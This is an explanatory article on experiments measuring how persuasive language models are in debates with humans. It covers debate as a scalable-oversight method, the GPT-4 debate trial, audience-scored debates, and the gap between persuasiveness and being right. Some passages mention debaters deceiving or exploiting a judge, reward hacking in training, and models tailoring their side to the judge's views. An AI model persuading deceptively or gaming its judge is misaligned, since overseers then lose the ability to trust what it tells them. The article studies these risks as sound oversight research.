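# Persuasiveness and correctness in debates between AI and humans on contested propositions

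## What it means to win a debate and what it means to be right

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue fluently for almost any position. Since 2024, researchers have run controlled experiments in which a model debates a person, or simply argues to one, about political and social questions, and have measured how much the person's opinion changed. The persuader is the party, human or AI, that argues for an assigned side, and the persuadee is the person whose opinion researchers measure. Most of these questions are contested propositions, meaning claims on which informed people disagree and for which no agreed answer exists, such as whether a country should raise a particular tax, so researchers cannot mark the persuadee's final opinion right or wrong. Other experiments use questions with a ground truth, meaning an answer that doesn't depend on the debate, as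 in a physics or probability puzzle. In these, researchers can measure both whether the persuader succeeded and whether the people who changed their minds ended up correct.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist. The definition covers both rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly through weaknesses in how the person decides. Jones and Bergen doubt that the two can be sharply separated, since a selective use of true facts could count as either, and they expect anyone instructed to change a mind to use a mixture. An opinion scale records the change in both cases. They also warn that falsity is hard to establish in practice, because the accepted status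 of many claims has changed over time, so even a ground truth is somewhat provisional.

### Debate as a way to train AI

Interest in who wins debates comes partly from a problem in AI training. Developers have people compare answers, then train models to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors.

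*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI agents to debate each other before a human judge. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training pushes each to maximize its chance of winning, typically by having a model debate a copy of itself. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only had to follow the objections as the agents raised them, without already knowing about passports.

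The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that wants to win should tell the truth as convincingly as it can. A second example shows why it might hold. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, where there are too many for any judge to count. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob points to the false one, Alice splits that half again, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge can therefore catch the lie by adding, subtracting and checking that one number.

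Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and a judge limited to fast computations, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge who checks one agent's answer with no opponent present can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them. They call the result an analogy because real judges make errors and real agents do not play perfectly.

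The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used no language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and a third program, the judge, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar, who had to name a false digit in advance, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so it was much more restricted than a liar in an ordinary argument.

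Irving and colleagues said the central claim was an empirical question in each setting, and they listed ways it could fail. One is that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to beat. They conceded that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They also thought a reader could accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they called for human experiments on value judgments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued more broadly that only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias.

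*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts a further difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. A debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest opponent had no concise rebuttal. Debate has nevertheless been used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an added turn of criticism and no assigned sides, which helped the AI judge stay robust as training went on. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open challenge.

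Experimenters cannot directly test the 2018 hope on contested propositions. The lie about primes fails because the argument narrows to something the judge can verify. An argument about a tax may narrow to two values that people weigh differently, and even if it narrows to a fact, experimenters have no answer key for the proposition as a whole. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between models on 145 subjective scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas. They could measure how often each debater won but, as they acknowledge, not how often the judge was right.

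### What the experiments measure, and in whom

"Winning" covers at least four different outcomes. The most common is attitude shift, measured by asking a person how much they agree with a proposition before and after the exchange, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Movement toward the persuader's side counts as positive. The person may be the persuader's opponent, as in the trial by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which people debated GPT-4. In other designs, the person has no side to defend and talks with the persuader for a few minutes.

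An audience verdict comes from people who listen to a debate and then vote on who won or report how their own views changed. It does not measure whether the debaters changed each other's minds. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which a third party picks the correct answer after hearing the debaters, so it requires questions with a known correct answer. It is usually compared with accuracy under consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may have been assigned the wrong side.

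The fourth outcome is behaviour, meaning what people do after an attempt to persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which models changed consumer choices, sabotaged business decisions and persuaded people to give money to charity.

These outcomes do not always occur together. A listener may vote for the better debater and keep their own opinion, or move fifteen points and still be on the same side of the question. Someone may report full agreement with a charity's aims and then give it nothing. When a question has two possible answers, experimenters can also measure the compliance rate, which is the share of people who end up giving the answer the persuader promoted. Jones and colleagues recorded both this rate and the change in confidence.

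### Why sides are random

Most of these experiments assign sides at random, partly because some positions are easier to defend than others. A persuader that always got the easy ones would look more skilled than it is. If it argues both sides of each proposition equally often, with different people, the easy and hard sides contribute equally to its average.

Another reason is that persuaders have their own preferences. Carro and colleagues first measured which position each of four models consistently took, then let each model choose a side before a judge described as having views that conflicted with that position. The models tended to choose the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they defended their original position. An experiment that let debaters choose their sides would therefore mix the effects of skill, prior leaning and guesses about the audience.

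With factual questions, letting the AI choose its side can also hide a judge's gullibility. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right over 90% of the time without supervising anything. Assigning sides at random exposes the judge's gullibility because the AI must argue for the wrong answer in about half the cases. Irving and colleagues similarly recommended random assignment in experiments with human debaters, because both debaters might otherwise choose to be honest. In the training game they proposed, however, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

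Even when sides are randomized, a study needs a baseline for how answers would have changed without a persuader. People asked the same question twice often give different answers, and those who started at an extreme tend to drift back toward the middle. A control group answers the questions without hearing the argument, and the persuasive effect is the difference in average final attitude between the people who heard the argument and the control group, in percentage points. The baseline matters most when the persuader always opposes the person's starting view, because ordinary drift then looks like persuasion. Jones and colleagues used this kind of opposition on their most important trials, with a calculated baseline instead of a control group. Their baseline gives a person with confidence $c$ in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, a probability of $(1-c)/2$ of switching by chance,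 which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone who is wholly unsure.

### Persuasiveness and truth advantage

Let $s_T$ be the average shift toward the persuader's side when that side is correct, and $s_F$ the average shift toward it when it is wrong. Two quantities follow:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{s_T + s_F}{2}, \qquad \text{truth advantage} = s_T - s_F.$$

Persuasiveness measures how far the persuader moves people on average. Truth advantage measures how much further it moves them when it has the correct side. On the wrong side, a shift of $s_F$ toward the persuader is a shift of the same size away from the truth. If a coin toss decides the side, the expected movement toward the truth is therefore

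$$\tfrac{1}{2}s_T - \tfrac{1}{2}s_F = \frac{s_T - s_F}{2},$$

or half the truth advantage. Persuasiveness drops out of the expression altogether.

The table compares two invented persuaders, A and B, with results from the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, in which GPT-5 or another participant tried to talk people out of their first answer to a factual or reasoning question. A moves people 12 points on an attitude scale when it is right and 10 when it is wrong, while B moves them 6 points when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The experiment's figures are percentages of people who switched to the persuader's answer. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

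| Persuader | Correct side | Wrong side | Persuasiveness | Truth advantage | Expected movement toward the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 12 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| B (invented) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5, Jones and colleagues | 78 | 63 | 70.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Human participants, Jones and colleagues | 65 | 33 | 49 | 32 | 16 |

A persuades nearly four times as much as B but produces a third of the net gain in correct answers. The real data show a similar pattern. GPT-5 changed more minds than the human persuaders did, but its net gain was 7.5 correct answers per hundred people, compared with 16 for the humans. These results illustrate the arithmetic but do not establish a difference between humans and models, because the experiment had only 263 such decisions and the gap between the two truth advantages was not statistically significant.

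A control group is needed to separate the effect of debate from that of simply reconsidering the question. Suppose people who only think about a factual question again drift 2 points toward the correct answer. This drift adds 2 points to $s_T$ and subtracts 2 from $s_F$, so persuasiveness is unchanged but truth advantage is 4 points too large.

The ranking of A and B also depends on how often they argue for the correct side. If that probability is $q$, the expected movement toward the truth is $q s_T - (1-q)s_F$, and A overtakes B once $q$ exceeds 62.5%. A powerful persuader is therefore useful if it nearly always argues for true things. Truth advantage measures the incentive at stake in the 2018 proposal, which is how much more a debater gains by taking the correct side when its reward is the judge's agreement. Sudhir and colleagues use the same subtraction on a logarithmic scale and call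 it the agent score difference. If a judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$.

When two equally able debaters argue opposite sides simultaneously, judge accuracy determines the truth advantage, which is the correct side's win rate minus the wrong side's. If the correct side wins a share $p$ of debates, the wrong side wins $1-p$, so the truth advantage is $2p-1$, which is zero when the judge is right half the time.

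On a contested proposition, an experimenter can still measure the shift in opinion produced by arguing for it and the shift produced by arguing against it. Suppose these are 12 and 10 points. Persuasiveness is their average, 11, whichever side is correct. The truth advantage is the difference between them, which is +2 if the proposition is correct, −2 if it is incorrect, and undefined if the question has no correct answer. With more participants, the experimenter can measure the two shifts more precisely, and with more propositions, collect more differences, but the signs of those differences remain unknown. Studies on contested propositions can therefore be used to estimate how persuasive a debater is, but not its truth advantage, however large the sample.

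## Live debates in which the opponent is the person to be persuaded

In some experiments, the person to be persuaded is also a debater. Two parties argue opposite sides of a contested proposition, and the researchers measure whether one of them ends up agreeing more with the other. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 900 people in the United States each debated either another participant or GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 had some personal data about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human "64.4% of the time", but that figure covers only the debate pairs in which the AI and the human were not equally persuasive.

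### How the trial worked

The researchers began with 60 propositions from debating websites and lists of practice topics. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes how they chose among these, looking for propositions that anyone could argue from either side without research. They had already left out whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster, which they considered too technical, and whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because arguing about it requires data. Leaving out the climate question matters here because questions that depend on data are the most likely to have a ground truth.

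Twenty US residents rated each proposition from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. The researchers dropped the 10 propositions with the most lopsided opinions, then the 20 that raters thought hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by opinion strength, which is the average distance of the agreement ratings $A_i$ from the neutral score of 3:

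$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} |3 - A_i|.$$

This produced low, medium and high groups of ten propositions each. The low group included keeping the penny in circulation, the medium group included using animals in research, and the high group included considering race in college admissions.

Participants filled in a short survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Every five minutes, the experiment's website assigned an opponent to each participant who had finished it, and drew a proposition and sides at random. Participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed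 whether they had debated a human or an AI. GPT-4 went through the same stages, with instructions to write only one or two sentences at each.

Some opponents saw the participant's survey answers, which researchers call personalization, and others did not. Two kinds of opponent (human or AI), with or without the answers, and three levels of opinion strength made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. Each condition had 50 debates, five on each proposition. The 600 debates involved 900 people because half of them had two participants.

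To measure persuasion, Salvi and colleagues converted each rating $A$ into agreement with the opponent's side:

$$\tilde{A} = \begin{cases} 6 - A & \text{if the participant argued for the proposition,} \\ A & \text{if the participant argued against it.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a woman rates mandatory school uniforms 4 and has to argue for them. Her converted score is 2. If she rates them 3 after the debate, her converted score rises to 3, so she has moved one point toward her opponent.

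Because sides were assigned at random, many participants argued against their own opinion. Suppose the same woman had to argue against uniforms, and her opponent's case for them moved her from 4 to 5. This also counts as a one-point shift toward the opponent, although she already agreed with the opponent. But random assignment averages out the drift of extreme answers back toward the middle, because that drift is as likely to be away from the opponent's side as toward it.

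### Results for each kind of opponent

The steps on a five-point scale may not be equally large, so the researchers compared odds instead of averages. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each threshold $a$ from 1 to 4, they modelled the odds that a participant's converted score after the debate was above $a$, given the score before:

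$$\log \frac{P(\tilde{A}^{\text{post}} > a)}{P(\tilde{A}^{\text{post}} \le a)} = \beta_T T - \beta_a - \beta_{Aa}\tilde{A}^{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $T$ indicates the kind of opponent. The coefficient $\beta_T$ is the same at all four thresholds, so a single odds ratio, $e^{\beta_T}$, compares that kind of opponent with the baseline, a human without personal data. The last column of the table gives each odds ratio as a percentage like the one in the headline.

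| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval | P value | Converted to a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | 54.9% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | 45.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the baseline. Without the data, GPT-4 could have been considerably more persuasive than a human debater or slightly less persuasive. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and reported that GPT-4 with the data was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.07). The article had originally claimed that the personal data made the difference.

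### What the 64.4% means

An 81.2% increase in odds is an odds ratio of 1.812, and the headline figure follows from it:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644.$$

The reason is easiest to see with one threshold, such as whether a participant ends up on the opponent's side of neutral. Pick one person at random who debated GPT-4 and another who debated a human. Let $p$ be the probability that the first ends up above the threshold and $q$ the probability that the second does. GPT-4 is ahead if only the first person is above it, which has probability $p(1-q)$. The human is ahead with probability $q(1-p)$. Otherwise the pair is tied. If we ignore the ties, GPT-4's share of the remaining pairs is

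$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = \frac{\text{OR}}{1 + \text{OR}}, \qquad \text{where } \text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

The next table applies the odds ratio of 1.812 to three invented starting points.

| Above the threshold after debating a human | Above it after debating GPT-4 | GPT-4 ahead | Human ahead | Tied | GPT-4's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 8.3% | 76.6% | 64.4% |
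| 40% | 54.7% | 32.8% | 18.1% | 49.1% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 80.9% | 24.3% | 13.4% | 62.3% | 64.4% |

GPT-4 is ahead in at most a third of all pairs in each of the three rows. The 64.4% applies only to pairs in which one of the two was more persuasive, as the paper's abstract specifies. Even for those pairs, converting the odds ratio to a percentage is exact only for a single threshold. If participants' scores after human debates were spread evenly across the five-point scale, the same odds ratio would put GPT-4 ahead in about 62% of untied pairs.

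A summary on the science news site Scimex, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, reported that GPT-4 was "64% more persuasive than human opponents". That would mean that GPT-4 moved people 1.64 times as far, or won over 1.64 times as many of them, and the trial found neither. GPT-4 scored 64.4% on a measure where two equally good debaters would each score 50%, so it did 14.4 points better than an even match. The odds ratio also doesn't determine how many more people GPT-4 wins over. In the table, the number above the threshold rises by 68% in the first row but only 16% in the last. The publisher's press release, which Scimex printed below the summary, has the more accurate "64% of the time" but leaves out the ties. Both versions also omit the confidence interval, which runs from 55.8% to 72.3% when converted in the same way.

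### How far opinions moved

Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that treats positions on the scale as ordinary numbers. Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.36 points further toward their opponent than those who debated a human (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). That is 9% of the length of the scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

Most of this gap comes from people moving away from human opponents. In the 2024 version, Salvi and colleagues reported that participants in ordinary human debates moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, toward the side they had just argued. Participants who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved an average of 0.14 points toward GPT-4's side. (The 2024 version covers only 820 participants, but both of these conditions were already complete.) The second figure has a standard error of about 0.10, based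 on a standard deviation of 1.18 across 150 people. So there is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human debaters, but only weak evidence that it moved people toward its own side.

The researchers suspected that people in these debates partly persuade themselves, because they write their own opening argument before they read the opponent's. If so, GPT-4 may have mostly cancelled out this self-persuasion. A control group that wrote arguments with no opponent would help to settle this, but the trial didn't have one. The trial can still compare human opponents with GPT-4, because everyone wrote arguments under the same rules, but estimating how far a debate with GPT-4 shifts opinion in absolute terms would require such a group.

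### Opinion strength and suspicion of AI

GPT-4 with personal data had a significant advantage over the human baseline on propositions about which people had weak or moderate opinions. On propositions about which they felt strongly, the odds of greater agreement were 64.2% higher than the human baseline, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.14). The other kinds of opponent did not differ significantly from the human baseline in any of the three groups.

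This result is poor evidence that strong opinions resist persuasion. Each group contains only a third of the debates, and the confidence interval for the high group runs from −14.7% to +216.1%, so the true effect there could be larger than the overall one. The result also depends on which conditions the analysis includes. The effect was significant in all three groups when Salvi and colleagues analyzed only the nine conditions they first planned, which left out the humans who received personal data.

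The groups are also doubtful, since the legality of abortion and the death penalty are both in the low-strength group and school uniforms are in the high-strength one. Salvi and colleagues found that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the trial's participants felt about the propositions. Participants' own starting positions predicted much better whether they would change their answer in either direction. Those who started one step from neutral were more likely to change it than those who started at neutral or at the extremes, who were about equally likely to do so.

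About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly said that their opponent was an AI, whereas those who debated a human were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent (confidence interval 3.0% to 83.3%).

Salvi and colleagues caution that the link between thinking the opponent was an AI and conceding to it is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine because no person gets the satisfaction of beating them. Or, since they guessed after the debate, the arguments may have impressed them and led them to conclude that an AI wrote them. When the researchers adjusted for these guesses, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data fell from 81.2% to 70.2% but remained significant, so suspecting that the opponent was an AI probably explains only a small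 part of the advantage.

### Debating an "American" or a "Chinese" chatbot

A more direct way to test the effect of a belief about an opponent is to randomly assign what participants are told about that opponent. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) did this with a chatbot's nationality. In April 2026, 403 US adults debated a chatbot introduced as either DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, or ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

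The researchers borrowed two propositions from the GPT-4 trial, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security and that social media makes people stupid. Participants rated their agreement with one of them and then discussed it for three rounds, always with a chatbot and not another person. The chatbot received each participant's rating and argued for the opposite side, so people here defended their own opinions.

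Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the debate, participants had rated the model labeled as Chinese lower on benevolence and integrity, but the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations. Participants who scored high on collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive pride in one's own national group, moved less whichever label they saw.

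The rise of 10.4 points probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot always opposed the participant's first answer and there was no control group to measure ordinary drift. The scale made this worse because its six options (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100) did not include a neutral one. A participant with no opinion might pick 40 or 60 at random each time. Whichever they picked first, the chatbot would take the other side, so their agreement with it would start at 40. It would average 50 on the second answer, an apparent shift of 10 points without any persuasion. The mean and standard deviation that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 41% of participants started at this mildest level of disagreement. If all of them had answered at random, they would account for about 4 of the 10.4 points. Most of them presumably had some opinion, but the size of the drift can't be determined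 without a control group.

GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, rated the opinion expressed in each of the participants' 1,209 messages without seeing the label or the chatbot's replies. In these ratings, expressed agreement with the chatbot rose by an average of 9.3 points per round, with estimates of about 7.0 for surveillance and 11.5 for social media. Explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round.

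Liu and colleagues interpret the slower movement on surveillance as a more guarded way of arguing about politics. That may be right, but each category had only one proposition, so something else about surveillance could explain the difference. Participants' own ratings showed no difference between the two topics. The average rise from the first message to the third was about 18.5 points, nearly twice the change participants reported, and the two measures correlated only modestly across individuals. Someone who writes "that's a fair point" may be conceding one argument, or just being polite, without changing their opinion much.

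### Limits of the format

The GPT-4 trial assigned sides to both parties, so some humans may have argued badly for positions they rejected, which could make GPT-4 look better by comparison. Salvi and colleagues found that the human opponents' prior opinions had no significant effect on persuasion (P = 0.22). When they kept only opponents who already agreed with their assigned side, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was larger, at +122.8%. The confidence interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, which supports the direction of the result but leaves its size very uncertain.

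The check doesn't account for the possibility that the persuadee, too, is defending a side they reject. Someone who argues against their own opinion for ten minutes may be glad to return to it, and this would count as a shift toward the opponent. The nationality experiment is closer to everyday political arguments, in which people usually defend what they believe, but its design makes drift harder to separate from persuasion.

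The human debaters were also at a disadvantage they might not have elsewhere. They were anonymous paid volunteers writing against the clock, and those who received personal data had to read it and work out how to use it within the same few minutes. Less restricted conversations might go differently. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin et al., 2025), a study designed to test this and run entirely in Hebrew, compared free conversation with a language model, free conversation with a person, and messages that a model wrote in advance. Comparing the first two conditions tests a model against a human without debate rules, and comparing the first and third tests whether a model is more persuasive when it can reply. The GPT-4 trial could not test the effect of replying because everyone in it had a live opponent.

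Both the GPT-4 trial and the nationality experiment measured opinions right after the conversation. Neither shows whether people still held their new opinion a week later, or whether it affected anything they did.

The models are old too. The GPT-4 trial used a version from June 2023, and the nationality experiment used GPT-4o nearly two years after its release. Newer models may be more persuasive, but these experiments can't show by how much. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, found no significant differences between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But they had only five results for GPT-3, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude 3, and warned that their analysis might have missed real differences.

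## Debates scored by an audience

In 2012, IBM began building Project Debater, a system to debate people aloud. To score a debate, IBM asked the audience to vote on the proposition before and after it, and the side that gained votes won.

### Project Debater and Harish Natarajan

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world universities championship, on whether preschool should be subsidized. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports a live audience of about 800. According to *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, then took turns giving two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. Project Debater argued for subsidies and spoke first in every round, so Natarajan gave the final speech.

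Natarajan beat IBM's AI. Audience support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). VentureBeat (2019) said the two sides tied at changing minds, with 17% moving each way, but this seems to count the same 17 points twice, as the AI's loss and as Natarajan's gain.

In a second poll, more than half the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and about 20% said so of Natarajan. Synced (2019) gives Project Debater's figure as almost 60%. The way the system built its speeches may help explain the difference. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written or edited beforehand, and tried to match what its opponent said against a list of claims it had predicted. Slonim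 and colleagues counted the words in its speeches on 78 other motions and found that 42% came from the articles and only about 14% went to rebuttal, so such a speech can be informative without answering the opponent very well.

Listeners can also feel informed by a false claim. Slonim's slide presentation *Project Debater* lists, among other errors, a line about global warming spreading the "malaria virus" into hilly areas. Malaria comes from a parasite, but a listener who didn't know that could have counted the line as new knowledge.

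The vote is hard to interpret. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could win over at most the 21% of the audience who did not already support subsidies, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. People also answer inconsistently, which hurts the side that starts ahead because it has more supporters to lose. If 26% of the people on each side had given the opposite answer the second time, about 21 points would have left the "for" side and 3 would have joined it, enough to account for the whole observed change. That is a lot of random switching, so Natarajan probably did persuade people, but it is impossible to tell how many without a control group. It is also impossible to tell from one debate how much of the result was due to his skill and how much to the advantage of speaking last. In June 2018, Project Debater had won one debate and nearly tied another, both before smaller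 audiences.

Because live debates are hard to repeat, Slonim and colleagues also paid raters to read speeches on those 78 motions and imagine themselves in the audience. In one test, 15 raters read each speech and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech. Project Debater scored significantly higher than every other automated method, including one based on the early language model GPT-2, but significantly lower than expert human debaters.

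In another test, 20 raters per motion read an opening speech by the system, a human expert's speech against the motion and a further speech by the system. They rated whether the first speaker's performance was "decent". The average rating was 4 or higher on 50 of the motions and above the neutral 3 on all but three. The human expert had recorded the speech in answer to a different opening speech, so the expert was not responding to the system. The raters did not say who won or whether their own opinions had changed. Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans still prevailed in debate.

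### A language model against experienced debaters

Five years later that conclusion no longer held for written arguments. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side for a motion and one against, and ran for six turns. Five independent raters assessed each anonymised debate, naming a winner and scoring the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

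The model won 256 of 500 individual verdicts, or 51.2%. If those verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. But the five people rating each debate were responding to the same arguments. If they always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 verdicts, and the margin would be about 10 points. So the model was roughly as good as its opponents taken together, though it could be somewhat better or somewhat worse.

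The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on mean performance score, ahead of 15 of the 20 humans. This looks better than an even record, and the quality scores may explain the difference. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, which included clarity, confidence and formality. It was level with them on most of the substantive dimensions, including convincingness, evidence and originality. If the performance score averages all of these, good presentation would raise the model's rank even if it did little to win debates. The ranking is also rough, because each human's score came from only about five debates, while the model's came from a hundred.

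The near-even record fits the convincingness scores much better than the presentation scores. This is weak evidence that the raters did not simply vote for the more polished debater, because the same person gave both the scores and the verdict, and someone who has decided that a debater won may then rate that debater as more convincing.

### Verdicts and changes of opinion

Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own position on the motion before and after the debate. Raters tended to shift toward the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or the human.

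One explanation is that the better case persuades raters, who then correctly report that it won. Another is that a rater comes to favour a side for some other reason, perhaps because one argument touched on personal experience, and then names that side as the winner. The answer to one question may also affect the answer to the other, as when a rater who has just declared a winner adjusts their stated opinion to match.

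Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' opinions moved toward the side they declared the winner. Prior opinion alone would predict the opposite. If raters always named the side they already supported, someone who began at 90 out of 100 in favour of a motion would say that the "for" side won. With ordinary drift, that person's second answer would on average be a little below 90, which is a move away from the declared winner. Prior opinion could still produce the observed movement if it affects how people hear the arguments, so that supporters of a side find its case stronger and leave more convinced than they arrived.

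*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) cites experiments going back to 1979 in which people's existing beliefs influenced how they interpreted arguments and how persuasive they found them. It also cites Durmus and Cardie's 2018 work, which examined the role of prior beliefs in predicting persuasion in debates. If prior beliefs predict how an individual votes, part of any win rate reflects who was in the audience.

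The arguments also matter. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) used 5,185 responses to balanced, factual and emotional arguments to train a program to predict how a reader's belief would change. Even without information about the reader's personality, the program did better than the 33% expected from guessing, so the argument itself partly predicted the change. This supports the idea that arguments change beliefs, but the experiment had no vote on a winner, so it doesn't show that verdicts identify the arguments that do.

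If a verdict mostly reflects the debate, different people should reach the same one. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators assessed the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were AI. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.86 for questions about the arguments, such as whether the reasons given were relevant, but only 0.41 for who won.

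People who saw much the same strengths in the arguments often disagreed about the winner. Their verdicts may contain a good deal of personal opinion, but a simpler explanation could be that many debates were close, so small differences in judgment decided the result. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, which gives some support to the simpler explanation. Their verdicts were not arbitrary, since the debater they named as the winner usually had the higher total for argument strength.

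De Wynter and Yuan then turned the transcripts into audio, with similar male voices for both sides, and played them to 15 listeners in three groups of five. Listeners who did not know that AI was involved said they had changed their position 62% of the time, compared with 34% and 35% in the two groups that did know. In the GPT-4 trial, by contrast, participants who thought they had debated an AI conceded more. With groups this small, a couple of unusually agreeable listeners could account for much of the difference between the groups.

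The same debates had far less effect on the people who took part in them. On average, 7 of the 15 listeners said that a debate had changed their mind, compared with only 3% of participants who debated ChatGPT and 11% of those who debated GPT-4 Turbo equipped with formal rules for argument. Participants, unlike listeners, had picked topics on which they already had strong opinions, so the gap can't be attributed to being in the audience. Still, it shows that an audience's reaction would be a misleading estimate of a debate's effect on an opponent. The listeners' before-and-after ratings also changed much less than their own accounts suggest. Ratings didn't change in the two groups that knew about the AI, and they changed only slightly in most debates in the group that didn't know.

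None of these studies settles whether raters' opinions influence their verdicts or the reverse. A design like that of Belluzzo and colleagues, in which five people rate every debate, could help answer this. Researchers could compare each rater's change of opinion with the verdicts of the other four. If opinions move toward the side that the others chose as the winner, something in the debate is probably changing them. If they move only toward the rater's own choice, the link between verdict and opinion is more likely to be specific to the rater. Asking half the raters for their opinion before the verdict, and half after it, would show whether one answer influences the other.

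### When the judge is also a model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model pick the winner. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) did this in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* for DeepDebater, a system for American policy debate. This school and college format is built around long quotations from published sources. DeepDebater uses teams of agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, which search more than three million such quotations from past tournaments, then write and criticize each speech.

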